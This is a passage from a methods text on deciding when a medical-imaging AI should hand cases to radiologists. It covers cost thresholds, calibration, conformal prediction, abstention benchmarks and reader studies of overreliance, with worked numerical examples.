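If one error is as bad as 20 handovers, a case should go to a human when the AI's chance of error is above 1/20, or 5%. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) trace this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 described the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

The hospital has to decide how many handovers it will accept to prevent one error, because a reader study can't measure that. The study can estimate the model's chance of error. A stated confidence of 95% means a 5% chance of error only if the model is calibrated. If it isn't, the investigator should use the model's actual error rate on earlier cases with the same stated confidence.

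Missing a cancer usually does more harm than raising a false alarm, so the two errors need separate limits. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 handovers and a false alarm is as bad as 5. The model should answer "absent" only if the probability of cancer is below 1/50, or 2%. It should answer "present" only if the probability of no cancer is below 1/5, so the probability of cancer is above 80%. Cases between 2% and 80% go to a radiologist. The model would hand over a case if it were 95% sure of "absent", but would answer if it were 85% sure of "present".

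### When the human can be wrong

If the radiologist is wrong with probability h, a handover costs r + hL instead of r, and the model should answer when

e < r/L + h.

If the radiologist is wrong 10% of the time, the earlier 5% limit rises to 15%. A handover is worthwhile only if the radiologist is sufficiently more accurate than the model.

The value of h must be estimated from cases like the ones the model hands over, which are usually harder than average. Radiologists can do badly on such cases without realising it. The Israeli news report *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (גואטה, 2026) describes a study from the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays but remained very confident. Using the error rate from an ordinary clinic would greatly overstate the benefit of handing over films like these. Investigators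 can get a better estimate by having radiologists read verified cases and calculating their error rate separately at each level of the model's confidence.

### Error rate against share answered

An error-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the model answers more cases. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model answers. To draw the curve, the investigator sorts the cases by the model's confidence, starts with the most confident, and gradually lowers the confidence threshold for answering. The table gives an example with 1,000 imagined films. Its last column assumes that one error is as bad as 20 handovers and that the radiologist is always right.

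| Lowest confidence answered | Films at this level | Errors at this level | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total cost, in handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 3 | 30% | 1.0% | 760 |
| 95% | 200 | 8 | 50% | 2.2% | 720 |
| 90% | 200 | 24 | 70% | 5.0% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 90% | 9.4% | 1,800 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 100% | 12.5% | 2,500 |

Answering only at 95% confidence or above gives the lowest combined penalty for errors and handovers. The model then makes 11 errors, which count as much as 220 handovers, and passes 500 films to the radiologist.

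The 5% limit from the cost rule applies to each case, or at least to each group of similar cases, not to the average error rate. If the hospital only required an average error rate of 5%, the model could answer 70% of the films. But it would be wrong on 12% of the films at the 90% level, so answering one of those would cost 2.4 handovers on average. The total cost would be 1,000 handovers, the same as sending every film to the radiologist. If the radiologist were wrong on 10% of the films handed over, the limit would be 15% and answering at the 90% level would become worthwhile.

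Like correctness AUC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidence ratings. But AUC averages over the whole range of confidence, while a hospital with a strict limit uses only the model's most confident answers. A model can have a respectable AUC and still make too many errors among those answers.

### Choosing a threshold that holds on new cases

The investigator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rate on another. Some of the many possible thresholds will have a low error rate on the first set by luck, and a search for the highest coverage tends to pick those.

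Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how often a threshold chosen on one group of questions breaks the error limit on new ones. They used five general-purpose vision-language models, three sets of questions about medical images and a limit of 20% errors. The simplest method, which takes the lowest threshold that meets the limit on the first group, broke the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 tests (53%).

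They compared this with Learn-then-Test, which accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence limit for its error rate is below 20%. It tries 100 thresholds and checks each strictly enough that the whole search has at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad one. Its thresholds exceeded the 20% limit in only 1 of 210 tests, with an error rate of 20.3%. But the method often accepts no threshold.

The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 films. If the model makes 11 errors in 500 answers on new films, the one-sided 95% upper limit for its error rate is about 3.6%. If it makes 35 errors in 700 answers, the observed rate is 5% but the upper limit is 6.6%, so the study hasn't shown that the model meets a 5% limit. Even if the model makes no errors, it takes at least 59 answers to show that it meets the limit. Checking a single level of confidence takes more films. The 8 errors in the 200 films that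 the model answered with 95% confidence are compatible with an error rate of about 7%, which would be too high for the cost rule.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but SLAKE, one of Khanmohammadi and colleagues' question sets, had 2,094 test questions about only 180 images. When they treated every answer as independent, one method of estimating confidence could meet the 20% limit while answering 27% of the questions. That share fell to 6% when they allowed for several models answering the same question, and to zero when they also allowed for several questions about the same image.

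A threshold that passes is reliable only for cases like those in the test. If the scanner, the patients or the wording of the question changes, the investigator has to test the threshold again.

### How well confidence works for handover

The stated confidence of current open models is a poor basis for deciding which brain scans to hand to a human. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues showed eight open-weight models 1,206 MRI slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and asked whether each slice showed a tumour or gross abnormality. About 70% did. For each model, they searched for the confidence threshold that gave the highest coverage within a given error limit. They compared that coverage with the coverage from a rule that ignores confidence and accepts every "yes", every "no" or every answer, whichever works best. The table shows the coverage for four of the models.

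| Model | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit | 20% limit, ignoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 0% | 57.8% | 0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

None of the eight models could answer any slices within the 5% limit. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the results, which favours the models, so the zeros are strong evidence. The positive figures are less reliable because they might be lower on new scans.

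Ignoring confidence worked better for two models, because their confidence mostly depended on which answer they gave. Gemma-4-12B's confidence averaged 97% when it reported a tumour and about 90% when it didn't, whether or not it was right. A threshold on this confidence does little more than separate "yes" from "no". Qwen3.6-27B's confidence looks more useful at the 20% limit because only slightly more than 20% of its "yes" answers were wrong (20.2%), and removing a few was enough to meet the limit.

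A threshold like this can fail when the patients change. If only 10% of the slices had shown an abnormality, 81% of Gemma's "yes" answers would have been wrong, compared with 17% in the actual sample. Testing on healthy people can be even more misleading. InternVL2.5-8B could answer every slice from healthy volunteers within the 5% limit because it reported a tumour on 4% of them, but it found only 42% of the abnormal slices from the glioma patients.

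The reference standard came from outlines that experts had drawn using several types of MRI scan, and some abnormalities may not have been visible on the one slice the model received. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis for four models, using only large lesions and normal slices well away from any lesion. Still, none of the four could answer any slices within the 5% limit.

Other ways of estimating confidence do better, but not well enough for strict error limits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested nine methods, including stated confidence, token probabilities and trained probes. They trained the probes on everyday photographs, then retrained some on half of the labelled medical questions and set the threshold on the other half. The table shows the coverage that Learn-then-Test allowed at a 20% error limit, with the five models' answers pooled.

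| Question set | Labelled questions | Best estimator without retraining | One retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

No estimator met a 5% limit for any model, but some models met a 10% limit, with coverage of up to 27%. Retraining could also be a poor use of labels when they were scarce. With 500 labelled questions, one model reached 49% coverage at the 20% limit when all the labels went into setting the threshold, but only 5% coverage when half went into retraining.

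Some of the benefit of retraining may have come from learning which questions are easy. A simple classifier given only the question predicted which SLAKE answers were right with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the original probe. The researchers also replaced medical images with unrelated photographs. The answers that stayed the same after the swap were less accurate on average than the others, but none of the trained probes gave them lower confidence. A language model graded all the answers, and the questions came from benchmarks rather than a hospital, so these figures don't predict how much work a radiology department would save.

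### Letting the model abstain

A model can also hand over a case by abstaining, but many models rarely do this when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues gave language models medical multiple-choice questions with an explicit option to abstain. Even highly accurate models often failed to use it when uncertain. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, the model Lingshu chose "none of the above" when it received an unrelated photograph instead of a mammogram, but not when it received a blank image or no image. A hospital should therefore use separate software, not the model, to check that a usable image has arrived.

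The RadLE benchmark now tests abstention directly. Datta, Buchireddygari and Kaza (2025) introduced the first version in *Radiology’s Last Exam (RadLE)*. It had 50 difficult cases and scored only the diagnosis. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% through its website and averaged 57% over three runs through its programming interface.

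RadLE 2.0 (2026) tested 16 models on 200 cases. For each case, a model gave a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answered "I don't know". According to The Decoder, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

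Other models led on other measures. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on a handover index that combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes on the uncertain ones. Open-weight and specialised medical models tried to answer almost every case and were often wrong. The laboratory says several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. It plans to add new models as they appear, so the rankings may change.

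The Decoder does not list the points for each confidence level. If the possible gain and loss are equal at every level, the scoring has a serious weakness. Suppose a level is worth s points, gained for a right answer and lost for a wrong one. A reader who is right with probability p can expect

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

When p is above 50%, this is positive and grows with s, so the reader does best by choosing the highest confidence. A radiologist who is 55% sure and one who is 99% sure should both claim full confidence. Below 50%, the reader does best by answering "I don't know". The levels in between are never the best choice, so readers would score best by treating the scale as a yes-or-no decision about whether to answer.

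Equal gains and losses also imply that an error is only twice as bad as a handover. A right answer avoids one handover, so it is worth 1 point compared with "I don't know". A wrong answer also avoids a handover, but if an error is as bad as L handovers, it is worth 1 − L points. A loss of 1 point therefore corresponds to L = 2. If an error is as bad as 20 handovers, a wrong answer should lose 19 points.

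To make every level useful, the losses have to grow faster than the gains, as in this example:

| Rating | Points if right | Points if wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | Below 50% |
| Low | 4 | −4 | 50% to 70% |
| Medium | 7 | −11 | 70% to 90% |
| High | 9 | −29 | Above 90% |

Moving from medium to high confidence gains 2 points if the answer is right and loses 18 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. The Brier score also rewards honest probabilities, but doesn't need fixed confidence levels. The study should give readers and models the scoring rule before they start, because it determines when they should abstain.

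### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a list of plausible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. For a 90% rate and a yes-or-no finding, the investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 films with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Record the probability the model gave to the right answer on each film.
3. Sort these probabilities and take the tenth smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.30.
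4. On a new film, list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model assigns a 95% probability to an opacity on a new film, the list contains only "present". If it assigns 60%, the list contains both answers, because "absent" has a probability of 40%. A natural handover rule is to use the model's answer when the list has one answer and send the film to a radiologist when it has two.

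The list is guaranteed to include the right answer at least 90% of the time, averaged over new films and over the possible choices of the 99 films. This holds for any model as long as the new films come from the same source as the old ones, though a model with poor probabilities produces longer lists.

But the model may still be right on fewer than 90% of the films it answers by itself. Suppose the list has one answer on 600 of 1,000 films and both possible answers on the other 400. A list with both answers can't be wrong, so if 10% of the lists miss the right answer, all 100 misses are among the 600 films that the model answers by itself. Its error rate on those films is about 17%. A hospital that wants to limit errors among the model's own answers should test that error rate directly, as Learn-then-Test does.

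When experts disagree, the guarantee applies only to the labels the investigator used in step 2. Suppose radiologists all agree on 800 of 1,000 films and split 60 to 40 on each of the other 200, and a model always lists only the majority's answer. Its lists include the majority's answer on 100% of films, but they include the next radiologist's answer on 92% (800 + 120 films), and on only 60% of the films where radiologists split.

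Stutz et al. found a gap of this kind in dermatology and closed it with Monte Carlo conformal prediction. In step 2, they draw several labels for each case at random from the spread of expert opinion, instead of using just one. A film with three votes for an opacity and two against would count as "present" in about 60% of the draws and "absent" in the rest. A model that gives "absent" a very low probability on many such films ends up with a lower threshold, so it lists both answers more often and hands over more cases.

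The guarantee is then about what the experts would say. Stutz et al. consider this the best guarantee available when nobody knows the true condition. If all the experts miss the same tumours, the lists can miss them too and still meet the guarantee. An investigator who has biopsy or CT results should use those as the labels in step 2. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over all films, and the lists may include the true condition much less often for the ambiguous ones.

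### Sorting cases by risk

Handover rules can also use the probability of disease instead of the model's confidence in its answer. In MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. At least one person read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test whether software can safely clear patients by itself. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues cite a mammography system designed to handle the cases it is confident about and leave only the rest to radiologists.

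Giving the riskiest mammograms more attention makes sense because even a high score usually leaves a lot of doubt in screening. Suppose 5 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 4 of them are among the 100 with the highest scores. Radiologists still have to find those 4 cancers without recalling too many of the 96 healthy women. The other 900 mammograms include only one cancer, so reading them all a second time would find at most one more.

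The radiologists in MASAI also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas, so the trial tested sorting and assistance together and can't show what the sorting rule achieved alone. This is still a reasonable test, because a hospital has to use the whole arrangement. A reader study can find a promising threshold, but radiologists may read differently when they know that software has already sorted the cases, so measuring the rule's effect on patients requires a trial in the clinic.

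### When the human is also unsure

When radiologists are nearly as unsure as the model, the cost rule can lead to the strange result that the model should answer the films it is least sure about. In the table of 1,000 films, the model was wrong on 40 of the 100 films at the 60% level. If radiologists are wrong on 38 of them, a handover lowers the chance of error by only 2 percentage points, less than the 5 points needed to justify it. This suggests that these films need something other than one more reading, and what they need depends on why the readers are unsure.

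Additional readers help most with oversights. Suppose a second radiologist reads each film, and a third reads it if the first two disagree. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, with an average of 1.18 extra readings per film. If avoiding an error is worth 20 readings, this improvement is worth 1.44 readings, slightly more than it takes. If each radiologist is wrong 38% of the time, the error rate falls only to 32%, and the improvement is worth 1.1 readings but takes almost 1.5. If all of them are unsure because the same part of the film is blurred, their errors will be related and the benefit will be even smaller.

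Further imaging is better when the film doesn't contain the answer. If a CT scan would reduce the error rate from 38% to 5%, it is worth 6.6 readings. The hospital has to weigh this against the scan's price, radiation and delay. For a very small lung nodule, a repeat scan months later may be the best option, and the handover should then include a date for the scan and a person responsible for it.

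Adding more readers or images won't settle a dispute about where a category begins. In the bone marrow example, the report should give both the strict and the lenient count and explain that the difference comes from the borderline cells. The treating doctor can then weigh both counts against the other test results.

When readers still disagree about a case, the report is most useful if it includes how many readers looked at it, how they split, why they disagreed, and what could settle the question. "Three of five readers saw a faint opacity, and a CT scan would settle it" is much more useful to a doctor than "possible opacity". The record can also include the model's output.

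A study of handover should report how many cases one radiologist settled, how many needed more readers or another test, and how many remained unresolved, instead of forcing a final yes or no on every case. If the study assumes that every handed-over film gets a correct answer, a model that hands over all its difficult films will look very safe, even if the radiologists can't resolve them either.

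## Measuring what the model's confidence does to human readers

A radiologist can make worse decisions with a well-calibrated model than without one. Suppose half the films in a set show an opacity. On one film, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of an opacity at 80%, and the model's estimate is also 80%. Each estimate is correct given the evidence behind it. If the two were based on unrelated signs, their odds of 4 to 1 would multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both are based on the same shadow, the chance is still 80%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be 14 points overconfident and may skip a CT scan that the patient needs.

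*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies correlation neglect, the economists' term for treating correlated sources of information as if they were independent. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a more general limit. Any fixed rule for turning several calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes be less accurate than its least accurate source, unless it essentially always follows the same source. Combining a radiologist's and a model's judgments can still work well, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee it.

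Most studies of AI in radiology test the algorithm by itself, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). To learn how a model's confidence affects decisions, investigators need a second study that measures how people read images with and without seeing that confidence.

### Three designs for assisted reading

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) reports an experiment that used all three common designs. The researchers had 227 radiologists assess chest films from 324 patients, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and the patient's clinical history.

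| Design | Main advantage | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Read without AI, then again with it | Shows which answers changed | The second look may help by itself |
| Separate sessions with a washout | Same reader and case, with and without AI | Memory, practice and dropouts |
| Random assignment, no case repeated | No memory of earlier readings | Chance differences between the groups |

In the first design, a radiologist who spots a missed nodule on the second reading might have spotted it without the AI. Researchers can measure this effect with a control group that reads twice without AI. The design also makes readers commit to an answer before they see the advice, so it can't show whether they would look less carefully with the AI's answer already on the screen.

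Readers may still remember cases after a washout period. Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, which suggests that the washout worked. Varying the order of the conditions, as VIPER did, stops practice from always favouring the same condition.

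A reader study can randomise cases or readers. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, each radiologist read a different random set of 15 patients under each condition. Randomising readers instead requires many more of them. If radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, comparing ten who use AI with ten who don't gives a standard error of at least 3.6 points for the difference, however many cases they read. A clinical trial such as MASAI randomises patients.

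A good compromise is a crossover study in which readers also record an answer before seeing the advice. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) used this design with 51 high-school students, who looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs with and without AI, 28 days apart. The students' first answers in the AI session matched the public labels 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI, so expecting advice did not seem to make them careless. Another 17 students missed the second session, a common problem with washout periods.

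To isolate the effect of the model's confidence, a study that compares readers with and without AI needs a third condition in which readers see the model's answer without its confidence.

### What to measure

Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that readers accept, and underreliance is the share of correct advice that they reject. Some studies divide by all readings instead. Baltay and colleagues, for example, report overreliance of 15.6%, but the AI was wrong on only 30% of the images, so the students accepted 52% of its wrong advice (15.6/30). By the same calculation, they rejected 27% of its correct advice.

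A reader who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so the investigator should also count changed answers. In the 2,550 readings with AI, the students changed 184 answers from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong, judged against the public labels. The investigator should report both numbers because the net gain doesn't show how many correct answers were lost. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that, with AI, residents' diagnoses changed from wrong to right for 4.1% of patients and from right to wrong for 1.5%.

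The third outcome is how much the reader's own confidence changes, measured separately for right and wrong answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, a study of early tooth decay, AI raised readers' confidence in both. Students' and general dentists' confidence became a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, while dental radiologists' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly clearly.

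A reader's confidence can also change when their answer doesn't. This happened in 14.6% of the residents' 2,230 mammogram readings in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Higher confidence is weak evidence that an AI system is useful, since even a fictitious one can produce it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students judged pictures of eardrums, and their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 6 with the supposed AI.

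Software should record the time spent on each case. Radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported that AI cut the average time to interpret a CT scan and write the report from 26 minutes to 13. Agarwal and colleagues recorded the time and found that AI slowed radiologists by 4%. The tasks were very different, since only the CT readers could copy a draft report, but self-reported times are also less reliable than recorded ones. The CT study also assessed bias by asking radiologists whether the AI had pushed them towards wrong conclusions, but people who have been misled often don't know it.

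Reader studies should report these outcomes separately for clear and ambiguous cases. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answer on each of 1,000 films and is right on 900 is calibrated overall.

| Films | Number | Model's errors | Reader's errors without AI | Reader's errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 130 | 108 |

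With AI, the reader's overall accuracy rises from 87.0% to 89.2%, but their error rate on ambiguous films also rises, from 25% to 29%. The model is more accurate than the reader on clear films and less accurate on ambiguous ones. Because it reports 90% confidence on every film, the reader can't use its confidence to tell when to ignore it.

### How radiologists used AI probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues found that AI did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although the AI ranked cases more accurately than 78% of them. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%. Their performance improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worsened when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their performance.

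To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence:

log odds with AI = b × (AI's evidence) + d × (log odds without AI).

A reader who correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI adds to their own evidence. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs.

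This can move a reader in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist puts the chance at 60% for one patient, and the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure implies odds about 3.9 times those at the 10% base rate, so it looks like evidence for an opacity. The fitted formula therefore raises the radiologist's estimate to 67%, further from the AI's. But the AI's estimate may be based on part of the same shadow that had already persuaded the radiologist, in which case it could be a reason for more doubt.

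Underweighting the AI can't by itself explain the harm, because a reader who moves too little in the right direction still benefits. The researchers used their estimates to sort the readings by whether counting shared evidence twice should do harm. In the quarter of readings where it should not, AI reduced the average distance from the reference standard by 0.095. The distance grew by 0.042 in the 22.5% where double counting should push readers the wrong way, and by 0.032 in the rest. Averaged over all readings, the change is close to zero.

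The reference standard was the average of five specialist radiologists' probability estimates, so the experiment measured agreement with experts rather than with a verified fact. The results were similar when the researchers kept only cases on which the panel was clearly above or below 50%. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the researchers leave open whether the findings apply to generative AI.

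Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data using 15 findings instead of the two main ones. Average accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of this calibration measure. This result is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used expected calibration error instead.

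A later experiment on fact-checking supports part of the explanation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. But in the radiology experiment, most cases that needed a radiologist were better read without the AI's prediction.

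A mathematical model may combine radiologists' assessments with an AI's output better than the radiologists do themselves. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, radiologists' AUC was 0.830 alone and 0.840 after they saw the AI's interpretation. The AI alone scored 0.859, and a model that combined its output with the radiologists' assessments scored 0.884.

### Changing how confidence is shown

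Few experiments have varied the confidence that readers see. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) did so for breast cancer diagnosis, with an AI that was about 80% accurate. Low confidence scores made participants agree with the AI less and take longer. High scores did not significantly change agreement, but performance fell slightly. The paper suggests overreliance as the reason, but overreliance would normally increase agreement, and there was no clear increase.

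This experiment suggests that low confidence works as a warning, while Agarwal and colleagues found that uncertain predictions did harm. The two findings may be compatible, because readers can take a "low confidence" label as a reason to be careful but a 30% probability of an opacity as evidence for one. To test this, an investigator could select cases where the model is unsure and show one group of readers the probability, another a warning, and a third nothing.

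Readers can also misunderstand the number. Baltay and colleagues displayed |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability of disease, so a probability of 50% appeared as 0% confidence and a probability of 75% appeared as 50% confidence. A student could easily have taken 0% to mean that the answer was almost certainly wrong, rather than as likely to be right as wrong. The study did not test how the students interpreted the number. A short quiz before the first case would do that.

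Listing possible diagnoses is another way to convey doubt. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to different formats of AI explanation and gave each 20 cases with CT or MRI images. HealthManagement reports that step-by-step reasoning helped most, while lists of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

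At the December 2026 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, researchers presented a mammography system that shows readers how reliable its interpretation is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives its sensitivity as 93% and its negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, as 94.6%. In ordinary screening, calling every mammogram negative would be right about 99.5% of the time, so the cases almost certainly included a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. Neither figure shows whether the reliability information reduced overreliance, which would require a comparison with the same AI without that information.

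### Persuasive explanations

In an August 2026 paper in *Radiology*, Jiyoung Song and colleagues studied how readers respond to a language model's confidence and reasoning. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first worked alone, then with help from one of two models, assigned at random. Because the unaided session came first, practice or a second look could explain part of any improvement.

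GPT-5 was right on 76% of cases when given clinical data and a radiologist's written description of the images, while GPT-4o was right on 27% when given the same clinical data and the images themselves. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the model changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. GPT-5's advice also included an expert's reading of the images, which a model working alone would not have.

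With better-quality rationales, the odds that readers rejected correct advice were 0.79 times as high, and the odds that they accepted wrong advice were 1.71 times as high, probably for each extra point on a five-point scale. These multipliers, called odds ratios, are the main results. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 40% chance means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

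Suppose readers reject 30% of correct advice and accept 40% of wrong advice. If the rationale were one point better, they would reject about 25% of correct advice and accept about 53% of wrong advice. With a model that is right on 76 of 100 cases, readers would then accept about 3.6 more correct suggestions and 3.2 more wrong ones. With a model that is right on only 27 of 100, they would accept about 1.3 more correct suggestions and 9.7 more wrong ones. Some of those readers would have been wrong anyway, but better explanations still do more harm than good when the model is usually wrong.

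The model wrongly diagnosed one patient's chest-wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, with a rationale rated 4 out of 5, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, three of five readers were wrong until the model suggested the right diagnosis, mucormycosis (a fungal infection), and all five then chose it. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 0.54).

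Readers were more likely to handle the model's advice well when its confidence was higher (odds ratio 3.82). This doesn't show that displaying confidence helped them, because a model is usually more confident on easier cases, where its advice is more often right and readers do better anyway. Only randomising whether readers see the model's confidence could separate these effects.

### Labels made with the AI's help

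Labels from people who saw a model's answers can't serve as an independent reference standard for that model. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 100 ambiguous films and is right on 80. Annotators who see its answers keep the correct ones, fix 10 of the 20 errors and accept the other 10. The model will match their labels on 90 films and look calibrated, although it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

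The advice can also make ambiguous films look clear. If 60% of radiologists would report an opacity on their own but 80% would after the model flags one, the chance that all five radiologists on a panel report it rises from 8% to 33%. Advice from a different algorithm, as in NuCLS, is less of a problem, but the two algorithms may share errors.

A similar distortion can arise when a model's users are scored against labels from the same source as its training labels. Baltay and colleagues trained their AI on other images from the same public collection as the test images. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the collection's labels. A radiologist and two residents then graded the 50 test images without seeing those labels or the AI's answers, and judged 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and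 the increase was not significant in the main analysis.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images, where the AI moved 116 answers towards the public label and 26 away from it. The new panel could be wrong, because its members agreed poorly before discussion (a kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale). But the result shows that an AI system can seem to help most on images whose labels are least certain.

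The choice of standard also changed the type of overreliance, even though the students' answers were the same. When the indeterminate images counted as healthy, students accepted wrong advice in 354 cases, of which 247 were false alarms. When the images counted as diseased, they accepted wrong advice in 533 cases, all of which were missed disease.

Hospital reports will have the same problem once radiologists write them with AI assistance, so an investigator who takes labels from reports should record when the hospital introduced the software and which version it used. If the only available labels come from readers who used AI, new readers can judge a random sample of the cases without it, including some where the model and the existing labels agree.

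## Applying the method outside radiology

Radiology suits reader studies because later tests can verify some answers, trained readers can judge the images independently, most categories are fairly stable, and no one is trying to hide the tumours. Forensic comparison, satellite damage assessment and baggage screening each lack at least one of these conditions, so a confidence rating that works in a hospital may fail in these fields.

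### Comparing faces

A forensic face examiner compares two images, such as a frame from a security camera and a passport photograph, and judges whether they show the same person. The reference standard in a test is excellent because the researchers know who is in each picture, although in a criminal case nobody may ever learn the answer for certain.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested five groups of people and four algorithms on the same 20 difficult pairs of faces. People rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the algorithms gave each pair a similarity score.

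| Readers | Number | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Face reviewers, trained for faster checks | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have a natural talent for faces | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithms from 2015, 2016 and 2017 (two) | 4 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96 |

Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's rescaled scores raised the median AUC to 1. This was better than averaging two examiners' ratings, which suggests that people and algorithms make different mistakes.

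The comparison between examiners and algorithms is less precise than it appears in the table. Twelve pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, so each AUC comes from only 96 comparisons between pairs. By a common approximation, the best algorithm's AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to show that it beat the median examiner. The researchers' tests allowed for differences between people but not between pairs of faces. Examiners also had three months and their own tools, while students had one session. The algorithms are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current software.

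The study measured how well people and algorithms ranked the pairs and didn't test calibration. Examiners gave a +3 to 0.9% of the pairs that showed different people. But the share of +3 ratings that are wrong depends on prevalence, as it does for a radiologist's "present" answers. If an examiner gives a +3 to half of same-person pairs, about 2% of the +3 ratings will be wrong when half the pairs show the same person. When only one pair in 100 shows the same person, as might happen when police check a long list of candidates, 64% will be wrong.

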